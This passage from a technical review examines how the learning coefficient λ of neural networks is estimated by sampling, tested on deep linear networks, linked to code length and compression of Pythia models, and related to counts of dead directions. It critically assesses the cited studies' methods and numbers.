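The pull toward w\* causes a larger bias. Suppose K = ½hw² in some direction, where h is the curvature. The pull narrows the range of w, so the direction adds ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate instead of ½. Urdshals and colleagues use nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models, which gives the following contributions.

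| Curvature h | Contribution to λ | Contribution to the expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

At these settings, the estimate mostly counts directions with a curvature well above 10. A gently curved direction adds little to the estimate, although it adds as much to λ itself as a steep one.

Real samplers add their own errors. Furman and Lau found that step size is the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't spread out fully before it ends, and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. As a check, they calculate how often an exact sampler would accept the same steps, and aim for 90 to 95 per cent. A lower rate is a sign of numerical error and calls for smaller steps, although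 their paper gives the opposite advice. They also discard the early part of each chain, while the loss is still rising.

The estimate can be negative, although λ never is. This happens when the chain reaches settings with a lower loss than w\*, which means w\* was not a minimum.

### Deep linear networks with known coefficients

In 2024, Furman and Lau tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact global λ. They generated 545 networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. Each had random layer widths and weights, and each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random lower rank. Each network's own output served as the target, so the starting weights were a perfect solution.

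| Parameters, about | Layers | Widths | Sampling steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

Furman and Lau report that the estimates match the theoretical values in all six classes, even when ordinary training has to find the solution first. The test clearly distinguishes λ from the nominal parameter count. No layer is wider than 3,000 units, so λ is at most 4.5 million, while half the nominal count in the largest class is about 50 million.

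Some chains diverged and produced no estimate. Computing time also limited the number of the largest networks. Every network in a class used the same sampler settings, and some chains had acceptance rates low enough to suggest instability.

The comparison also mixes two quantities. The sampler estimates the local λ at one solution, while the formula gives the global λ, which is the smallest local value over all solutions. Suppose a network multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, one invertible and the other of rank 1. Small changes to the second matrix can change all sixteen entries of the product, so the local λ is 8. The global λ for a target of rank 1 is 7. An estimate of 7 at this solution would match the formula but be wrong. Furman and Lau expected the local and global values to be close but did not know that they were.

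Fewer checks were available for non-linear networks. On a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units, the fast sampler agreed almost exactly with a slower one that uses all the data at every step. Both samplers use the same formula, so the comparison tests the sampling, not whether the estimate equals λ. In another test, Furman and Lau rescaled one layer of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and undid the scaling in the next layer. The estimate stayed the same, as it should under a symmetry, but only because they manually adjusted each layer's step size to match the rescaling.

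### Estimates during training

Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate while training a deep linear network with five inputs and five outputs. The target was a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Starting from very small weights, such a network learns one direction at a time, so its matrix is approximately rank 1, then rank 2, and so on up to rank 5. The estimate rose with each increase in rank.

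A 5 × 5 matrix of rank r has r(10 − r) independent parameters. If the estimate equalled half this number, it would be 4.5, 8, 10.5, 12 and 12.5 for ranks 1 to 5. Furman and Lau use rises in the estimate to detect the transitions, but do not compare the size of the rises with this count.

The exact local λ does not rise. Random starting weights give every matrix full rank, and even a very small singular value is not zero. As long as each hidden layer has at least five units, small changes to the weights can therefore alter all 25 entries of the product, so λ stays at 12.5 throughout.

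The curvature does change. While one layer's weights are tiny, changing the next layer's weights has little effect on the output. The chains here had only 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, with 10,000 data points. If β is 1/log n, a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about a tenth of its full ½ by the last step, and one with a curvature of 20 contributes almost nine tenths. The estimate therefore rises as more directions become steep enough to contribute noticeably. It counts used parameters at a limited precision, like the count for a weak unit at a limited sample size.

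Chen and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2023 for a toy model of superposition, with more features than units. As Urdshals and colleagues summarise it, the loss falls as the coefficient rises, both when a Bayesian learner receives more data and when gradient descent runs for longer. This agrees with the counts, because a network that stores more features accurately has to constrain more of its parameters. Theory explains the pattern in the Bayesian case, because a lower loss outweighs a lower coefficient once there is enough data. Nobody has derived the same result for gradient descent.

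### A code that leaves out the free weights

The code-length theorem of Urdshals and colleagues gives λ a meaning in bits that doesn't depend on sampling. The theorem uses a two-part code, in which the message describes first a distribution and then the data. Grünwald and Roos trace this idea to Jorma Rissanen's work in 1978.

A network can produce infinitely many distributions, so the sender and the receiver, who both know its architecture, agree on a finite grid of them. Every distribution in the model lies within a divergence of ε from some point on the grid, where divergence means the expected extra loss from using one distribution in place of another. A grid point whose near-equivalents fill a volume V(ε) of parameter space gets a codeword of length

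log(total volume / V(ε)).

Distributions that many parameter settings produce therefore have short codewords. The codeword identifies the distribution without listing the weights, so the sender never transmits a dead hidden unit's weights, just as nobody needs to transmit a program's padding.

The sender finds the distribution that best fits the n data points and transmits the nearest grid point. The message is longer than one coded with the true distribution by the length of the grid point's codeword plus the loss from using an imperfect distribution.

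A finer grid lengthens the first part and reduces the second. The best compromise is a spacing ε proportional to 1/n. The best-fitting distribution differs from the true one by about 1/n, so a grid finer than that adds bits without improving the fit much. If the grid is coarser by a factor g that grows with n, the first part shrinks by only λ log g, while the second can grow in proportion to g.

If ε is proportional to 1/n, the second part of the excess stays bounded and, by the volume law, the first part becomes λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. However, λ describes the volume around the true distribution, while the code uses a grid point that depends on the data. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the volumes around these two points are close enough to give the same leading terms.

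Their proof assumes a finite set of possible outcomes, probabilities above some fixed positive minimum, independent data points and a true distribution that the network can produce. Consecutive words in a text are not independent, so for language models Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each stretch of text that fits the model's input window as one data point.

### From the theorem to rounded weights

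To connect the theorem with practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. Rounding d weights to a grid with spacing s confines the network to a cell with a volume of about s^d. If the cell may be no larger than the region where the excess loss is below ε, the number of bits per weight is about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The cell and the region can have very different shapes, though, so comparing their volumes is not enough. Take a network with 1,000 weights, of which ten are used and the rest are free, so λ = 5. At a tolerance of one in a million, the formula gives 0.1 bits per weight, or 100 bits in total. That total is right for a code that assigns ten bits to each used weight and none to the others. But if every weight has to use the same grid, the used weights still need a spacing of about a thousandth, so all 1,000 weights take about ten bits each, or 10,000 in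 total. Uniform rounding therefore saves no bits on free weights unless the method also removes them.

### Compressing language models

The experiments use Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues used nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies saved between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. For each copy, they estimated λ, compressed the model by several methods, and recorded how much compression it took to raise the loss by 0.5.

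| Method | Change to the model | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Round every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values | Models with higher estimates need more values; straight-line fits have R² of at least 0.98 |
| Factorisation | Keep only the largest singular values of the matrices in selected layers | Models with higher estimates mostly need more parameters; the relation flattens late in training for the largest model |
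| Relative noise | Add noise in proportion to each weight | Models with higher estimates mostly tolerate less noise |
| Absolute noise | Add equal noise to every weight | No simple relation |
| Pruning | Zero the weights of randomly chosen attention heads, then retrain for 1,000 steps | The loss curves were too irregular for a comparison |

The close fits that Urdshals and colleagues report for quantisation cover only selected ranges of training steps and exclude other points. For two of the small models, the method failed on the last saved copy. The fits were also worse with a cruder method that set the range of allowed values by the largest weight instead of searching for the best range.

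The fits support the formula for bits per weight less than they seem to. In the formula, the logarithm of the number of allowed values rises in proportion to λ, whereas the fits use the number itself. The formula also gives far too few bits when it uses the measured estimates of λ. These are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, and a tolerance of 0.5 makes log₂(1/ε) equal to 1. With an estimate of 500, the formula would give the largest model less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Even the coarsest rounding in the experiment allows three values per weight, which takes about 1.6 bits. Urdshals and colleagues list these low estimates as a serious problem with current practice.

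Training time could also explain the correlation. The estimated λ and the number of values that quantisation requires both rise through most of training, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting the number of values against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. A stronger test would compare models at the same stage of training, or find a stage where λ falls and check whether the model becomes easier to compress.

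Pruning would have been the most direct test of whether unused parts lower λ, because it is the only one of these methods that removes whole components. But the experiments pruned heads at random rather than targeting unused ones, and the results couldn't be compared with λ. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress, but the experiments didn't measure how much any particular unused unit contributes.

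### Telling dead directions from symmetries

Two 2026 preprints by the same author instead look for individual dead directions and measure how slowly the loss rises along each one.

The method uses the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a change in the weights. If moving a distance t in some direction changes the predictions by an amount proportional to t^k, the excess loss grows as t^(2k). The response to a further small step is proportional to t^(k−1), so the Fisher information, which squares this response, scales as t^(2(k−1)). Plotting the Fisher information against t on logarithmic scales therefore gives a line with slope 2(k − 1), which determines k. An ordinary used direction has k = 1, and a dead one has k of at least 2.

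Shirodkar proves that, for smooth parts of the solution set, a single dead direction of order k adds 1/(2k) to λ. This is the rule that gave ¼ for a copied tanh unit.

A symmetry also leaves the loss flat, but for a different reason. Along a straight symmetry direction, the Fisher information stays close to zero however far the weights move. A curved symmetry, such as a rotation, is harder to recognise because a straight line soon leaves the curve. The Fisher information then rises with slope 2, as it does for a dead direction with k = 2. *Measuring Dead Directions* distinguishes the two cases by the size of the values. In one vision model, the values for a rotation inside an attention layer were about a million times smaller than those for an ordinary direction.

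The method only examines directions in parameter space that another procedure has already proposed. That procedure looks for combinations of a layer's inputs or gradients that hardly vary, and the count leaves out any dead structure the procedure misses.

### Counts in trained networks

*Measuring Dead Directions* reports counts for a small vision transformer trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. The transformer has six blocks with 1,024 hidden units each, and the counts come from the deepest block with dead structure. The first column gives the activation function and the strength of weight decay. The last two columns give the fall in λ if every dead direction were completely free, and the fall if each still added 1/(2k) to λ.

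| Activation and weight decay | Measured k | Dead dimensions | Fall in λ at ½ each | Fall in λ at ½ − 1/(2k) each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ReLU, 0.1 | 3.00 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Squared ReLU, 0.2 | 3.00 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| GELU, 0.1 | 2.02 | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| GELU, 0.2 | 2.03 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The measured orders agree with those expected from the activation functions, 3 for squared ReLU and 2 for GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). A larger vision model, trained first on other images and then on the CIFAR-100 dataset, had no dead units. Its smallest unit had incoming and outgoing weights nearly half as large as those of a typical unit, and the model's only flat directions were symmetries.

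Whether a spare unit dies also depends on how the network is trained. In one experiment, a wide network learned the function of a narrow teacher, so it had more units than it needed. With exact targets, spare units died under ordinary gradient descent and under two common variants, Adam and AdamW. When the targets contained a little noise, the network trained with AdamW used its spare units to fit the noise, and none of them died. The number of units a task needs therefore doesn't determine how many a trained network uses.

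Turning these counts into a value of λ is less reliable than measuring k. A dead unit in these networks has incoming and outgoing weights that are all close to zero, where the solution set crosses itself. Along the diagonal of the cross K = w₁²w₂², for example, k is 2 and 1/(2k) is ¼, but λ is ½. *Measuring Dead Directions* has separate rules for crossings, which give the right λ in twelve cases with known answers. Without further work, these rules fail for deep linear networks with layers wider than one unit.

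For trained networks, however, it uses a simpler formula,

λ̂ = N/2 − D × (½ − 1/(2k)),

where N is the total number of directions and D is the number of dead ones. The formula counts each dead unit as one direction, so with k = 3 a dead unit lowers λ by ⅓. This is far too small. In the earlier example of a tanh unit with ten inputs and three outputs, λ falls by 5 when all 13 weights go to zero, from 13/2 to 3/2. With k = 2, the formula gives a fall of only ¼. Half the number of parameters that become flat would be 6.5, which is too large, because keeping the unit silent still adds 3/2.

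Several copies of a used unit cause a similar problem. Splitting two copies apart is a direction with k = 2. For 100 spare tanh copies with one input and one output, adding ¼ for each copy gives an increase in λ of 25, while taking the smallest contribution, as for a simple crossing, gives ¼. The exact increase is 6.36.

### Dead counts and sampled estimates

*Measuring Dead Directions* also compares the formula with the sampler on transformers trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number. Of the 18 saved copies, 11 gave usable estimates, and these came from only seven distinct models. Some of the rest gave negative estimates.

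Across the seven models, the two measures agreed moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Models trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, had between 508 and 721 dead directions. Models trained with a version of Muon modified to account for symmetries had between 17 and 106, and all of them ranked as more complex than the Muon models on both measures. At most 4.4 per cent of directions were dead, which implies a total of about 16,400. Going from 17 dead directions to 721 therefore lowers the formula's value only from about 8,190 to 7,950.

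Some of the reported sizes are hard to reconcile. *Measuring Dead Directions* gives the width of these transformers as 8, with four times as many hidden units in each block. The two matrices around those hidden units would then hold 512 weights. The paper reports 715 dead dimensions for one such block, so either the width or the count must mean something else.

The sampled estimates agree better with a measure based on curvature. For each direction with curvature h, this measure adds ½ × h/(h + c), where c is a fixed threshold. In a separate group of networks trained with seven optimisers, its rank correlation with the sampled estimates was 0.82 for the feed-forward layers and 0.79 for the attention layers. The correlation was only 0.29 for a plain count of rank or dead units. The agreement with the curvature measure is unsurprising because the pull toward w\* gives each direction in the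 sampler a contribution of the same form, with c = γ/(nβ).

Both preprints report only their author's own checks. Shirodkar verified fourteen of the theoretical results in Lean, a proof-checking program, and tested the recovery of 1/(2k) numerically on three controlled families of models. *Measuring Dead Directions* planted directions of known order in small networks and recovered the right order each time. These checks support the measurement of k, but not the formula that converts a count of dead units into λ.

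Weight decay should provide the clearest test of that formula, because it drives weights to zero during training. In one run on modular addition, the number of dead dimensions grew from 188 to 562 while k stayed at 3. By the formula, the 374 new ones lower λ by about 125, compared with 187 if they were completely free. But when *Measuring Dead Directions* compared checkpoints from a single run, the formula's values and the sampled estimates moved in opposite directions. This may be because the remaining weights become more tightly constrained as others die. Their higher curvature would then raise the sampled estimate, even if the exact λ were falling.
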